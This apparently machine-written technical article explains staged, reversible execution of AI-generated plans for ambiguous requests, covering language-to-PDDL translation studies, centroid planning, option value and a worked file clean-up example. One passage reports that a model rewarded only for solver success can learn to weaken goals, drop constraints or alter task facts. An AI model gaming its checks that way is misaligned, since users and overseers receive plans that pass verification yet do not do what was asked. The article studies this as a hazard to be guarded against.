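# Staged and reversible execution of optimised plans when a request has conflicting readings

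## How a request becomes an optimised plan, and how its readings conflict

Staged and reversible execution is a way of carrying out a plan when the request behind it could mean more than one thing. The agent, a program or robot that acts for a user, starts with the steps that help under every plausible meaning. It delays irreversible steps and replans as it learns more about what the user intended. The approach matters most when an optimiser produces the plan, because someone must first write down a goal, and the optimiser then pursues exactly that goal.

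Increasingly, a language model turns a user's sentence into a formal goal, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, usually at the lowest cost. Software or a robot then carries out the sequence. Researchers split the work this way because language models handle loose English well and, at least in the early years, planned badly. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, concluded that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, was much better suited to translation than to planning.

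### From a sentence to a plan

*Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026), a study of how people instruct robots, describes a classical planning problem in terms of the available actions, the entities in the environment and the relations between them, and a goal. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which uses two files. The domain file holds the general rules, chiefly the list of actions, each with preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what becomes true or false afterwards). The problem file describes one situation by listing the objects present, the facts at the start, and the goal.

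The goal can be tiny. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, work on planners that test video games, and they give this one for a strategy game:

```
(:goal
  (and
    (made p1 pulse_tank_type)
    (<= 1000 (resources p1))))
```

The goal is for player 1 to have made a pulse tank and to hold at least 1,000 resources. The planner starts from the initial facts, finds the actions whose preconditions hold, and computes the state that each would produce. It repeats this from the new states until it reaches one in which both conditions are true, then returns the list of actions that led there. Practical planners estimate the remaining distance to the goal to avoid most of this search, but they use the same test at the end.

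The language model translates the English request into those few lines, and it usually has to fill in details the request leaves out. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the instruction "Set a table for two", the model wrote a goal with cups, plates and utensils that the instruction had not mentioned. Filling in details mostly helps the user, but it can also discard alternative meanings. Xie and colleagues treat the goal as a sample from a probability distribution, *g* ~ *p*(*g* | *q*), where *q* is the prompt containing the request and the description of the domain. If a request has one sensible meaning, nearly all the probability is on equivalent versions of one goal. If it has several, the probability is spread over several goals, and a pipeline that samples once gives the planner one of them and no record of the others.

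A *reading* is one plausible interpretation of a request, and a *candidate goal* is the formal goal that expresses it. Some readings overlap. Li and Porfirio discuss a robot told to "clean the spill", for which the formal goal might be isClean(floor). That goal lets the planner choose between mop and rag, although the user may care which one the robot uses. Mopping would satisfy both a user who only wants a clean floor and one who wants the robot to use the mop. The conflict is harder when readings exclude each other. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) gives the example "deal with the cup", which could mean setting the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away. No final state satisfies all three.

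### Why a correct plan can serve the wrong goal

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Both properties depend on the goal in the file. Suppose the game tester wanted player 1 to finish with a tank and a healthy economy, the model encoded this as the two conditions above, and the game lets players sell buildings. A plan that builds the tank and then sells the whole base to raise 1,000 resources is valid. If selling takes fewer steps than mining, the plan is also optimal.

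A planner that minimises cost removes every step the goal does not require, so if the model leaves something the user wanted out of the goal, the plan will include it only by chance. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) reports a mild case from a dungeon game. Human assessors ranked plans in which the player picked up a sword above even the reference plan. The planners had omitted the sword because the stated problem could be solved without it, but the assessors seem to have valued going in prepared.

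The planner cannot detect such a mismatch because the request is not among its inputs. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) write the check as a function of the generated files alone: (*b*, *d*) = *E*(*y*), where *y* is the PDDL specification, *b* records success or failure, and *d* holds the error messages. The messages can therefore report a syntax error or an unreachable goal, but not a goal that omits part of what the user asked for. Dropping a condition tends to make the problem easier, so an incomplete goal may even raise the planner's success rate.

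A model rewarded only for solver success can learn to weaken goals, remove constraints or alter the facts that define the task. Partly to limit this, Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on solver feedback, with separate roles for writing, judging and repairing the specification. On four domains of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, it reached 70.8% solver success and 66.3% success that was also faithful to the text, so about one in sixteen of the solved specifications did not match the text.

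### How often the translation goes wrong

Balyo and colleagues tested the goal-writing step by itself. They collected 90 plain-language requests across eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on games. Colleagues at their company wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had no PDDL experience and had not seen the domain files. Only 45 of the requests could be expressed in the given domain, and the correct answer to the rest was to say that they could not. Six 2025-generation models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered between 92% and 96% of the requests correctly.

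The more worrying errors are those in which a model wrote a goal for a request that the domain could not express, because the planner then has a goal to solve. The six models together made 18 of these errors, two to four each on the 45 inexpressible requests, and refused 9 requests that the domain could express. Models wrote many more of these unwarranted goals with an earlier version of the prompt, before the researchers added examples of legitimate reasons to refuse.

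Ambiguity was one of those reasons, but the test hardly measures it. Only one request, to build an army of five tanks, is labelled "deliberately ambiguous", because the game has several kinds of tank, and the paper does not report separately how the models handled it. Another request asks for a rocket launcher, a radar, a rifleman and a factory, then states that the goal is to have produced a pulse tank. The list counts this request as expressible, although one careful reader might encode only the tank and another all five items.

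In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had models write the whole problem file, including objects and starting facts. Their pipeline accepted a file only if it parsed, conformed to the domain, led to a plan, and passed both a plan validator and a "critic", a further language model call that compared the file with the description. The model had up to three attempts. The researchers then compared the results with reference files.

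On 60 problems in PDDL 2.1, which extends PDDL with time and numbers, GPT-4.1-mini with one worked example had 73% of its files accepted, but 7% matched the reference. The gap was wider for stronger models. GPT-5.5 had 97% accepted and 13% matching, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 100% accepted and 22% matching.

The comparison requires the same objects, facts, goal and optimisation target, though their names may differ. Rosa and colleagues warn that a mismatch does not prove a wrong meaning, so these figures should not be read as error rates of 80 or 90%. In their results on the Planetarium benchmark, whose domains allow a test of equivalent meaning, Opus 4.7 without examples got all 60 problems right in meaning, but only 77% matched in structure. No such test was available for the PDDL 2.1 problems, so the mismatches there include both real errors and harmless variation, in unknown proportions.

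In a smaller but more direct manual audit, they read 24 outputs against the original descriptions and agreed with the critic's verdict in 13. Of the 12 files that the critic had accepted, 3 were unfaithful. The critic is also instructed to prefer accepting a file that matches one reasonable literal reading when several interpretations are plausible. That rule is fair for grading, but in a deployed system it would let an ambiguous request through all five checks with one reading silently chosen.

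The most dramatic figures come from scheduling, but they need cautious interpretation. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generated 600 tasks of 5 to 100 steps, with durations and rules about the order of steps. Four language models translated each task into both PDDL 2.1 and a scheduling format for CP-SAT, a constraint solver.

| Measure | What it checks | PDDL 2.1 | CP-SAT |
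|---|---|---|---|
| Action count match | The file has the right number of actions | 99.08% | 100% |
| Duration match | Every action has the right duration | 24.17% | 99.82% |
| Dependency recall | Required orderings present in the file | 10.35% | 99.16% |
| Goal completeness | Required goals present in the file | 1.06% | 100% |
| Makespan accuracy | The plan has the right total time | 45.04% | 98.25% |
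| Plan accuracy | Right total time and a valid plan | 5.17% | 94.20% |

The 99.08% measures only the number of actions, so a file with five actions for a five-step task passes, whatever the actions do. The paper defines the 1.06% in two ways. In the methods section, it is the share of required goals that a file encodes, while in the results caption it is the share of tasks that pass. A separate tally, which found incomplete goals in 99.5% of the PDDL outputs, is more consistent with the caption. Some of the shortfall may also come from how completion facts are named. In the paper's cake recipe example, the goal includes a generic "step done" fact for all five steps but the specific completion fact for only the last, and it counts as incomplete. The CP-SAT files contain only actions and dependencies, so there is no separate goal for the model to get wrong.

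Even so, the gap between 45% and 5% in the PDDL column shows that many plans had the correct total time but the wrong structure, and the solver returned them without reporting an error. In a control experiment, the models first wrote a plain list of actions, durations and orderings, and ordinary code converted the list into PDDL 2.1. Plan accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, so most of the errors had arisen when the models encoded the content in PDDL rather than when they extracted it from the text.

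Nearly all the tasks in these studies have one right answer, so they measure mistranslation and provide little evidence of how often real requests have conflicting readings. Mistranslation is also becoming less common. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were right at least 93% of the time on the classical problems where Rosa and colleagues could test meaning. Ambiguity will not decline in the same way, because even a flawless translator has to pick one goal or pass both along when a sentence supports two.

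### Keeping several formalisations

Passing on both readings is technically feasible. The *Planning in the Dark* system does something similar, though its alternatives are action schemas (the formal preconditions and effects of each action) rather than goals. Its motivating example is a request to put new books on shelves, which one person might mean as quickly, in any free space, and another as sorted by category. In the experiments, some generated schemas allowed only books of the same category to go together and others ignored category, so the same request led to different plans.

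Huang and colleagues ran several copies of a language model, set to produce varied output, and had each write a schema for every action in the domain. Ten copies gave 31,483 possible sets with one schema per action, and the planner could find a plan with 10.9% of them. A filter then used a model to turn each schema and the English description of its action into vectors, and discarded schemas whose vectors didn't align closely with those of their descriptions. The planner could find a plan with 23.0% of the 1,051 remaining sets.

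When business students with no planning background wrote the descriptions, the number of solvable sets before filtering rose from 3,419 to 8,039. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that looser language yields more interpretations. It probably does, but as they acknowledge, a solvable set can still misdescribe the task, so the count will also include errors.

The system next computes a plan for each surviving solvable set and ranks the plans by how well their schemas fit the text. An expert may choose from the top of the list. All of this happens before execution, and the system uses the alternatives only to find one good plan. Because the ranking scores each plan against the user's words, it can't determine which reading the user intended when the words support two. That information has to come from another source, often later.

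Pipelines can also hold several goals. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot system in which the language model predicts a set of symbolic goals that would satisfy the instruction, and the planner checks possible action sequences against that set. Any of those goals is an acceptable outcome, whereas with conflicting readings, reaching the goal of the wrong reading is a failure.

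### Commit, ask, cover or stage

When a request has several possible goals, the simplest approach is to commit to the most likely one, and most systems do this by default. *Tru-POMDP* (2025), a paper on household robots, observes that pipelines that combine language models with planners generally assume a fixed goal and ignore uncertainty about what the person intends. Committing is reasonable when one reading is far more probable than the others, or when mistakes do little harm.

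Asking before acting resolves the conflict if the user is available and knows the answer. It takes the user's attention, and it depends on the agent noticing the conflict, which a later section examines. *OntoPlan* (2026), a robot planning framework, most often asked for clarification when its testers gave it impossible instructions, but there were only ten of these. Impossible instructions are also easier to detect than ambiguous ones, because the search for a matching object or action finds nothing, whereas an ambiguous instruction still produces a good plan.

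The agent can also look for one plan that is acceptable under every reading, as mopping is for the spill. If the candidate goals are *g*₁ to *gₙ*, the plan must end in a state where all of them are true. Such a plan may be longer than any single goal would need, and for the cup no such plan exists.

Staged execution has a weaker requirement, because the agent needs only a first stretch of actions after which every *gᵢ* is still reachable. A robot told to deal with the cup can walk over and pick it up whether it will end up setting the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away. Dropping the cup down a rubbish chute would rule out the first two, so the robot can leave that step until later.

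### The parts of staged execution

Staged execution combines three practices. The agent first takes *agreed steps*, which are actions that help, or at least do no harm, under every remaining candidate goal; the next section shows how to test for this. It places an *approval gate* before irreversible steps, where execution stops until a person approves the next action or a stated condition is met. It also uses *receding-horizon replanning*, in which it plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, observes the result, and plans again.

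The other two practices are incomplete without replanning after each step. A run of individually harmless steps can use up the time or fuel that one of the readings needs without ever triggering a gate on irreversible actions. Replanning lets the agent check that every remaining candidate goal is still achievable and drop candidates that new information has ruled out.

Staged execution works only if the intended reading is among the candidates and the missing information arrives before the steps shared by all the candidates run out. If the readings already differ on the first useful action, staging amounts to asking the user which reading they meant.

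It also needs a way to sort actions by whether the agent can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give definitions for software agents that other authors largely share. An action is *reversible* if another action restores the world exactly, as deleting a newly created file does. It is *compensable* if no exact inverse exists but a further action leaves the world in an acceptable state at some cost, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. It is *irreversible* if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup. Actions that only read information change nothing, so they need no undoing. *Task-State Governance* (2026) makes the same distinctions for agents that operate graphical interfaces, where an unsubmitted checkbox is reversible and deleting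 an account archive is irreversible.

Which of these labels applies to an action depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a file can thus be reversible on a machine with backups and irreversible on one without them. A later section covers how they classify real tools on this basis. They also keep reversibility separate from severity, because a compensable action can do serious harm before it is compensated for.

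Compensation also depends on the reading. Zhai and colleagues require it to leave the world in a state that is acceptable under the specification that finally applies, which is not yet known when a request is ambiguous. A cancellation fee may be trivial if the user wanted the trip at any price, but unacceptable if their main concern was the budget. An agent that classifies its steps under only its preferred reading can therefore misclassify them.

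## One file clean-up under three readings

A small example shows how an agent can work out which steps to take early and which to hold. The example is constructed, and its figures come from no real system. A user tells an agent to "clear the old files off the project server", which could mean any of the following:

- Reading A: move the old files to an archive, where people can still find them.
- Reading B: delete them, because server storage costs money.
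- Reading C: erase them, because they contain records that the company may no longer lawfully keep.

For simplicity, the agent treats the old files as one block, and if C is right, every file in it contains such records. The example also assumes that the records have passed their legal limit only if the user meant C. In a real company, the legal position would depend on the records themselves, so the agent would have to check them as well as work out what the user meant.

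The agent writes a candidate goal for each reading, finds a plan for each goal, and compares the plans to find agreed steps.

### Finding steps that the plans share

Suppose the server offers two commands that act on all files older than a given date. One moves the files to the archive in 6 minutes, and the other deletes them in 4. The fastest plan is the move command under A and the delete command under B or C. With only these plans, the agent can do nothing useful while it waits for an answer, because moving the files is wrong under C and deleting them is wrong under A.

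On a slower route, the agent first lists the old files (1 minute) and marks each one with its owner, date and type (2 minutes). It can then copy the marked files to the archive (2 minutes) and delete the marked originals (2 minutes). Archiving this way takes 7 minutes and deleting takes 5. Each takes one minute longer than the quick command, but all the plans now begin with the same two steps.

Listing and marking files leaves them where they are, so these steps do no harm under any reading. The list should hold only file names, dates and similar details, because quoting the records would create another copy of them. These steps also help the user clarify the request, since "what should happen to these 4,000 invoices?" is easier to answer than "what did you mean by old files?"

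The comparison can be written as a test. Let *h*\*(*s*, *g*) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state *s* to goal *g*. If the agent has taken some steps from the start *s*₀ and reached *s*, the extra cost of those steps under candidate goal *gᵢ* is:

```
extra_i = cost of steps taken + h*(s, g_i) − h*(s0, g_i)
```

Zero extra time means that the steps begin a fastest plan for that goal, and infinite extra time means that they put the goal out of reach. Listing and marking take 3 minutes and leave 4 minutes of work under A and 2 under B or C. The extra time is therefore 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 minute under A and 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 minute under B or C. An agent that required zero extra time would find no agreed first step here, while one that allowed an extra minute would find two.

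Planning researchers measure this kind of overlap for a different purpose. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) study how to lay out places such as airports so that an observer can tell early where someone is heading. Their measure, *worst-case distinctiveness*, is the largest number of steps a person can take on an optimal plan before the goal becomes clear. In their example, a traveller enters a room with a domestic gate and an international gate. Some of the shortest routes to the two gates share their first four steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

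A long overlap is useful to a staged agent, but the agent can't use worst-case distinctiveness unchanged, because it counts the steps that optimal plans for any *two* goals share. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) first defines the measure for a pair of goals, as the longest opening found in plans for both. In the file example, B and C have the same optimal plan, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 1. The shared step is the delete command, which is not an agreed step because it destroys files that the user wants to keep if A is right.

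The measure also considers only optimal plans, so it misses the route through listing and marking. To compute it, Keren and colleagues give a planner two copies of the agent, one for each goal. The copies can act together until they split, and each joint step gets a discount small enough that neither copy ever leaves an optimal plan. In the file example, with one copy for each of the three readings, the quick commands take 14 minutes in total and the slower route takes 17, so a discount of more than 1.5 minutes for each of the two shared steps would favour the slower route. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), by the same researchers, later extended the measure to agents that depart from optimal plans on purpose or by mistake.

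### Why a backup is not neutral

Careful administrators often make a backup before they change anything. Under A, copying the files to the archive is half of the remaining work. Under B, the copy is unnecessary and adds a small storage charge, but the agent can still delete everything afterwards. Under C, the backup is itself a breach because it creates another copy of records that the company should not have.

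A planner can easily miss this, because a goal like the one for the pulse tank describes only the state at the end. With the old files as a single object, the three candidate goals might be:

```
A: (and (in-archive old) (not (on-server old)))
B: (and (not (in-archive old)) (not (on-server old)))
C: (and (not (in-archive old)) (not (on-server old)))
```

B and C have become the same goal, so a program that removes duplicates would drop one of them. Even if the agent keeps both, it will accept a plan for C that copies the files, deletes the originals and then deletes the copy. The final state is correct, but the company has broken the rule before reaching it. Copying also passes a test that checks only whether every goal is still reachable.

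One repair is to record the history in the state. Both the copy action and the quick move command add a fact, `was-copied`, which no action can remove. The goal for C then requires that fact to be absent:

```
C: (and (not (in-archive old)) (not (on-server old))
        (not (was-copied old)))
```

Copying now makes C permanently unreachable, so its extra cost under C is infinite. The same method works for other harm along the way, such as an email that the agent sends and later retracts. It works only if whoever writes the goal anticipates the harm, because the planner will not report a missing condition.

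### Labelling what each reading requires

An agent following several plans needs a record of which steps belong to which reading. The planner Cassandra labels steps in a way that suits this. Pryor and Collins, who describe it in *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), designed it for plans such as driving along one road, or another if the first is blocked. They use *contingency* to mean one possible combination of outcomes of everything that is uncertain.

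A positive label on a step names a contingency in which the agent must perform it, and a negative label names one in which the agent must not. If a step has neither label for a contingency, performing it there does not affect the goal, but Cassandra does not guarantee that the step will be executable. Pryor and Collins illustrate negative labels with a plan to get a coin heads up. The agent tosses the coin and turns it over if it lands tails up. The turning step must have a negative label for heads, because turning the coin over would then leave it tails up.

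Cassandra's uncertainty concerns facts and the outcomes of actions. Every contingency has a copy of the same goal. To use the labels for an ambiguous request, the agent would treat each reading as a contingency and give it its own candidate goal. The slower route through the file example then has these labels:

| Step | A: archive | B: delete to save money | C: erase unlawful records |
|---|---|---|---|
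| List and mark the files | Must | Must | Must |
| Copy them to the archive | Must | May | Must not |
| Delete the originals when no copy exists | Must not | Must | Must |

A step is agreed if it isn't a "must not" under any remaining reading. At the start, only listing and marking are agreed. The labels don't reflect how much time or money a step takes. Copying is a "may" under B because the agent can still reach the goal, even though copying takes extra minutes and adds a storage charge.

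Cassandra also plans how to find out which branch to follow. For each uncertainty, it adds a *decision step*, whose preconditions are goals of knowing certain facts. The planner must then find actions that achieve these goals, as it does for any other goal. In the driving plan, the agent has to travel to a junction where it can check the traffic before it decides. For the files, the agent would need to know which reading the user intended, so the planner could add a step that asks the user.

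The rule inside the decision step would need to change so that it tests the user's answer. To save effort, Cassandra checks only the facts that a branch needs in order to succeed. Pryor and Collins accept that the agent may therefore follow a branch meant for a different contingency, since it will reach the goal anyway. This is unsafe when the request has conflicting readings, because the agent can delete the files successfully whatever the user meant. Checking that the delete branch will work therefore gives no reason to choose it.

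Cassandra doesn't use probabilities, and it assumes that every possible outcome is known in advance. Pryor and Collins describe the implementation as too slow for practical use, and they leave out the problem of alternating between planning and acting. For an ambiguous request, the assumption about outcomes means that the labels protect only the readings on the list. A later section covers cases where the true reading is missing.

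### Choosing where to wait

The agent knows from the labels which steps to avoid, but it may still have to choose where to stop. A forest ranger faces a similar choice when pitching camp before knowing which of several sites will catch fire. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning* to introduce two kinds of waiting place. A *centroid* is a reachable state with the lowest average cost of reaching the possible goals. A *minimum covering state* is a reachable state with the lowest maximum cost of reaching any of them.

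In a later paper on stopping an opponent whose goal is unknown, Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, give each goal a weight. Their centroid minimises

```
(1/|G|) × Σ w_G × h*(s, G)
```

where the sum runs over the set of possible goals, |G| is the number of goals in it, and *w_G* is the weight of one goal. If the agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it can use those as weights. Dividing by the number of goals does not change which state is best, so the table below omits that step. It also assumes that the agent can delete the archive copy in 1 minute.

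| State | Minutes left: A | Minutes left: B | Minutes left: C | Weighted cost if C ignores past copying | Weighted cost if C forbids copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Listed and marked | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Copied, originals in place | 2 | 3 | 3, or impossible | 2.5 | Infinite |
| Copied, originals deleted | 0 | 1 | 1, or impossible | 0.5 | Infinite |
| Deleted, no copy | Impossible | 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

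If the goal for C specifies only the final state, the centroid is the finished archive. The agent would move every file there before asking, because it could then satisfy B or C by deleting files for a minute. If the goal for C also forbids copying, the centroid is the state in which the agent has only listed and marked the files.

If a goal is unreachable from a state, the cost to that goal is infinite, and any positive weight on the goal makes the state's weighted average cost infinite too. Such a state cannot be a centroid when some other reachable state leaves every goal possible. The start state is one such alternative if the agent can reach each goal from there. The state after permanent deletion is therefore never a centroid, even though deletion finishes the job immediately under B and C. This no longer holds if the agent sets the weight of an unlikely reading to zero.

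Karpas (2022), in *A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States*, turns the search for a centroid into an ordinary planning problem. The method resembles the one for worst-case distinctiveness. It makes a copy of the world for each goal and applies shared actions to all the copies at once until a special "split" action, after which each copy continues separately. Shared actions have zero cost and separate actions keep their normal cost, so the lowest-cost solution splits at the state with the lowest total cost to the goals. Every copy must reach its goal, so a solution cannot split at a state from which one of the goals is unreachable.

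The method assigns no cost to shared actions, so it does not count harm they do unless that harm makes a goal unreachable or more costly to reach afterwards. A backup made before the split would have zero cost even if it were illegal. Pozanco and colleagues also leave out the cost of reaching the centroid, though they suggest adding it. Because a centroid depends on an average, steps towards it can make one goal harder to reach. In the table, copying reduces the work left under A but increases it under B. An agent that waits at a centroid therefore still has to run the test for agreed steps on the way there.

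Exact centroids used to be slow to compute. The first exact algorithm examined every reachable state and solved a planning problem for each goal from each one. On 20 small word-building puzzles, it found states that cut the average cost to the goals by 36%, but it took about six minutes per puzzle. The fastest approximation took a tenth of a second but cut the average cost by only 6%. Karpas's method found centroids for all 90 test problems in his comparison, while the exhaustive search found them for 54 in the time allowed. For minimum covering states, Karpas's method did well on standard planning problems but solved only 1 of 40 grid maps. Exhaustive search solved 33, because the maps had so few positions that it was easy to check them all. More recently, Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo (2024) reported algorithms that scale much better than either approach in *Computing Planning Centroids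 and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search*.

### Whether an answer is worth waiting for

A centroid minimises the work that remains, but whether the agent should stop there depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how long an answer would take.

Suppose the agent has listed and marked the files and asks the user which reading they meant. The answer will take 4 hours, and each hour of delay adds a loss of 5 under every reading. Permanent deletion loses 1,000 under A, because someone would have to recreate the files. Archiving loses 10 under B, for the archive's minimum charge, and 200 under C, for the breach. Deleting the archive later recovers neither amount. A correct action loses nothing, and the few minutes of computing time are negligible.

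| Choice | Loss under A (0.5) | Loss under B (0.3) | Loss under C (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Archive now | 0 | 10 | 200 | 43 |
| Wait, then follow the answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss. Committing to the most likely reading would mean archiving at once. That is far better than deleting, but its expected loss of 43 is more than twice that of waiting. C, the least likely reading, accounts for 40 of the 43.

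The result depends on the hourly penalty for delay. If it exceeds 43 ÷ 4 = 10.75, the total penalty for waiting four hours exceeds 43, and the agent should archive immediately. At the original penalty of 5 an hour, archiving becomes better if the answer takes longer than 8.6 hours, or if the probability of C falls below 0.085 and the probability of A rises by the same amount.

Waiting is useful only if it produces information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that no further study can resolve. The user might not reply, in which case the agent would lose 20 to the delay and still have to archive, for a further expected loss of 43. With probability *q* of a usable answer, the expected loss of waiting is 20 + 43(1 − *q*), which is below 43 only when *q* is greater than 20/43, or about 47%.

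The economists Arrow and Fisher worked out the general form of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which began from a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain quantities as known. They asked whether to develop a piece of wild land now or preserve it for the time being. Development is irreversible, whereas preservation leaves both choices open, and the benefits of each will be clearer later. Preservation has an additional benefit, which Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*, because the person who waits can use what they learn in the meantime.

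Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result using the example of a planned motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose irreversible actions more often than they should, even if they have no particular dislike of risk, and called this the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in the laboratory. Subjects who expected to learn more before their next choice took a less irreversible position at first. The theory is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, and the effect does not always hold when someone can choose how much to develop or how many files to delete.

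Fisher later set out the two-period version in a short derivation. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), θ stands for whatever is unknown today, *B*₂(0, θ) for the later benefit of leaving the land alone, and *B*₂(1, θ) for the later benefit of developing it. The option value is

```
E[max{B2(0,θ), B2(1,θ)}] − max{E[B2(0,θ)], E[B2(1,θ)]}
```

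where E is the expected value. In the first term, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the better action. In the second, they pick the action that looks better on average and keep to it whatever θ turns out to be. Choosing after learning cannot do worse on average, so the difference is never negative. The derivation works with money or any other measure of benefit, and it does not require the decision-maker to dislike risk.

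In the file example, θ is the intended reading, and benefits are negative losses. An agent that knows the reading loses nothing, while the best single action chosen without knowing it has an expected loss of 43, so the option value is 43. An agent that made Henry's mistake and forgot that an answer was coming would calculate an expected loss of 63 from waiting, 20 for the delay and 43 for archiving afterwards, so it would archive immediately.

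The figure of 43 does not by itself justify waiting, because it leaves out the cost of the delay. Subtracting that cost of 20 leaves a net gain of 23. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that economists use "option value" for both quantities. The 43 corresponds to the quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, which measures the benefit of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. The 23 corresponds to Dixit and Pindyck's definition, developed for business investment, provided that never clearing the files would be worse than archiving them now. Traeger shows that the two definitions can differ and lead to different decision rules, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. If delay cost 12 an hour, the quasi-option value would still be 43, but waiting would cost 48. The Dixit and Pindyck value, which by definition is never negative, would then be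 zero, and the agent should archive the files now.

A staged agent should use the net figure in its comparison when deciding whether to stop at a gate. Doing so also avoids a confusion about the word "irreversible". Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since nobody can recover an afternoon spent playing tennis. The four hours the agent spends waiting can't be recovered either. A rule against every irreversible loss would therefore forbid waiting too, so the agent has to compare the sizes of the losses.

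Those amounts will usually be guesses. The OECD chapter describes a study of forest conversion in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. The decision in the file example also depends heavily on the amounts chosen. If the loss from an unlawful copy were 50 instead of 200, archiving at once would have an expected loss of 13, and the agent should not wait.

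### Planning again when the answer comes

Suppose the user replies that the files should go to the archive. The agent drops B and C, plans from the current state, and finds that copying the marked files and deleting the originals will take 4 minutes. The quick move command would no longer save time, because the agent has already done the work that made the slower route longer.

A partial answer from the user can be enough. If the user replies "nobody needs these any more", that rules out A, and the probabilities of B and C rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Deleting the files satisfies both readings, so the agent doesn't need to ask which one the user meant. But deletion is irreversible, and the user may have misunderstood which files the question was about, so a sensible approval gate would show them the marked list before the agent proceeds.

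If the user replies instead that there is no legal limit on keeping the files, the agent can drop C, and the probabilities of A and B become 0.625 and 0.375. Deleting the files immediately has an expected loss of 625, compared with 3.75 for archiving them immediately. Asking another question would incur a loss of 20 if the answer again took 4 hours. The agent should therefore archive the files without resolving the remaining ambiguity. Copying them was forbidden before the reply but is now an agreed step.

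None of the planning methods described here combines agreed steps, an approval gate and repeated replanning. Cassandra prepares its branches before execution starts. Worst-case distinctiveness and centroids describe a fixed set of goals, which someone has to update as information arrives. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* comes closer because it alternates between acting and observing. In its main example, a police patrol does not know which station a fugitive will use to leave the city. The patrol starts moving towards a centroid of the possible targets and rules out goals as it watches the fugitive. However, it learns from an opponent's movements, and the setting has no user who could explain the goal or approve a step.

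## Delayed specification games: acting before the objective is known

A centroid calculation shows an agent where to wait, but leaves out what the agent could achieve while it waits and how soon the user will answer. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models both. In its *delayed specification game*, an assistant starts with only a probability distribution over objectives, and a human reveals the true one at a random later time. The model shows how the assistant should act until then.

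Turner and colleagues were concerned with side effects, such as a robot breaking furniture because its objective mentions only crossing the room. They also describe an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and parks near many likely ones. The same mathematics applies to an ambiguous request if each reading is treated as a possible objective. The uncertainty is then about what the user wants, which is not true of every case in later sections.

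### An assistant that cannot see the reward

The model is a kind of Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step decisions. The world is in one of a finite number of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward function* R gives each state a number for how good it is for one objective, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

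Later rewards count for less. A reward one step from now is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, a reward two steps from now is multiplied by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The *best attainable value* V\*(s) is the expected discounted total that an agent starting in state s would collect with the best policy for R.

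Turner and colleagues take their definition of an *assistance game* from Shah and colleagues (2021). The game adds a human who shares the assistant's reward function. Only the human can see this function, so the assistant has to work towards an objective it doesn't know.

Turner and colleagues simplify this considerably. Their human takes no actions in the world, stays silent until the random time, and then communicates the whole reward function in one message. The assistant can't affect the timing and learns nothing about the objective until the message arrives. It then follows the best policy for the revealed objective. The hard part is choosing the *prefix policy*, the assistant's rule for acting before the message. In the file clean-up, one prefix policy would be to list and mark the files and then wait.

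Rewards in this model accumulate at every step, whereas a PDDL goal describes only the final state. An unlawful copy of the old records would therefore reduce the total reward at each step while it existed. If the harm continues after the agent deletes the copy, the state still needs a marker such as `was-copied`, because the reward depends only on the current state.

### Reward before the answer and ability after it

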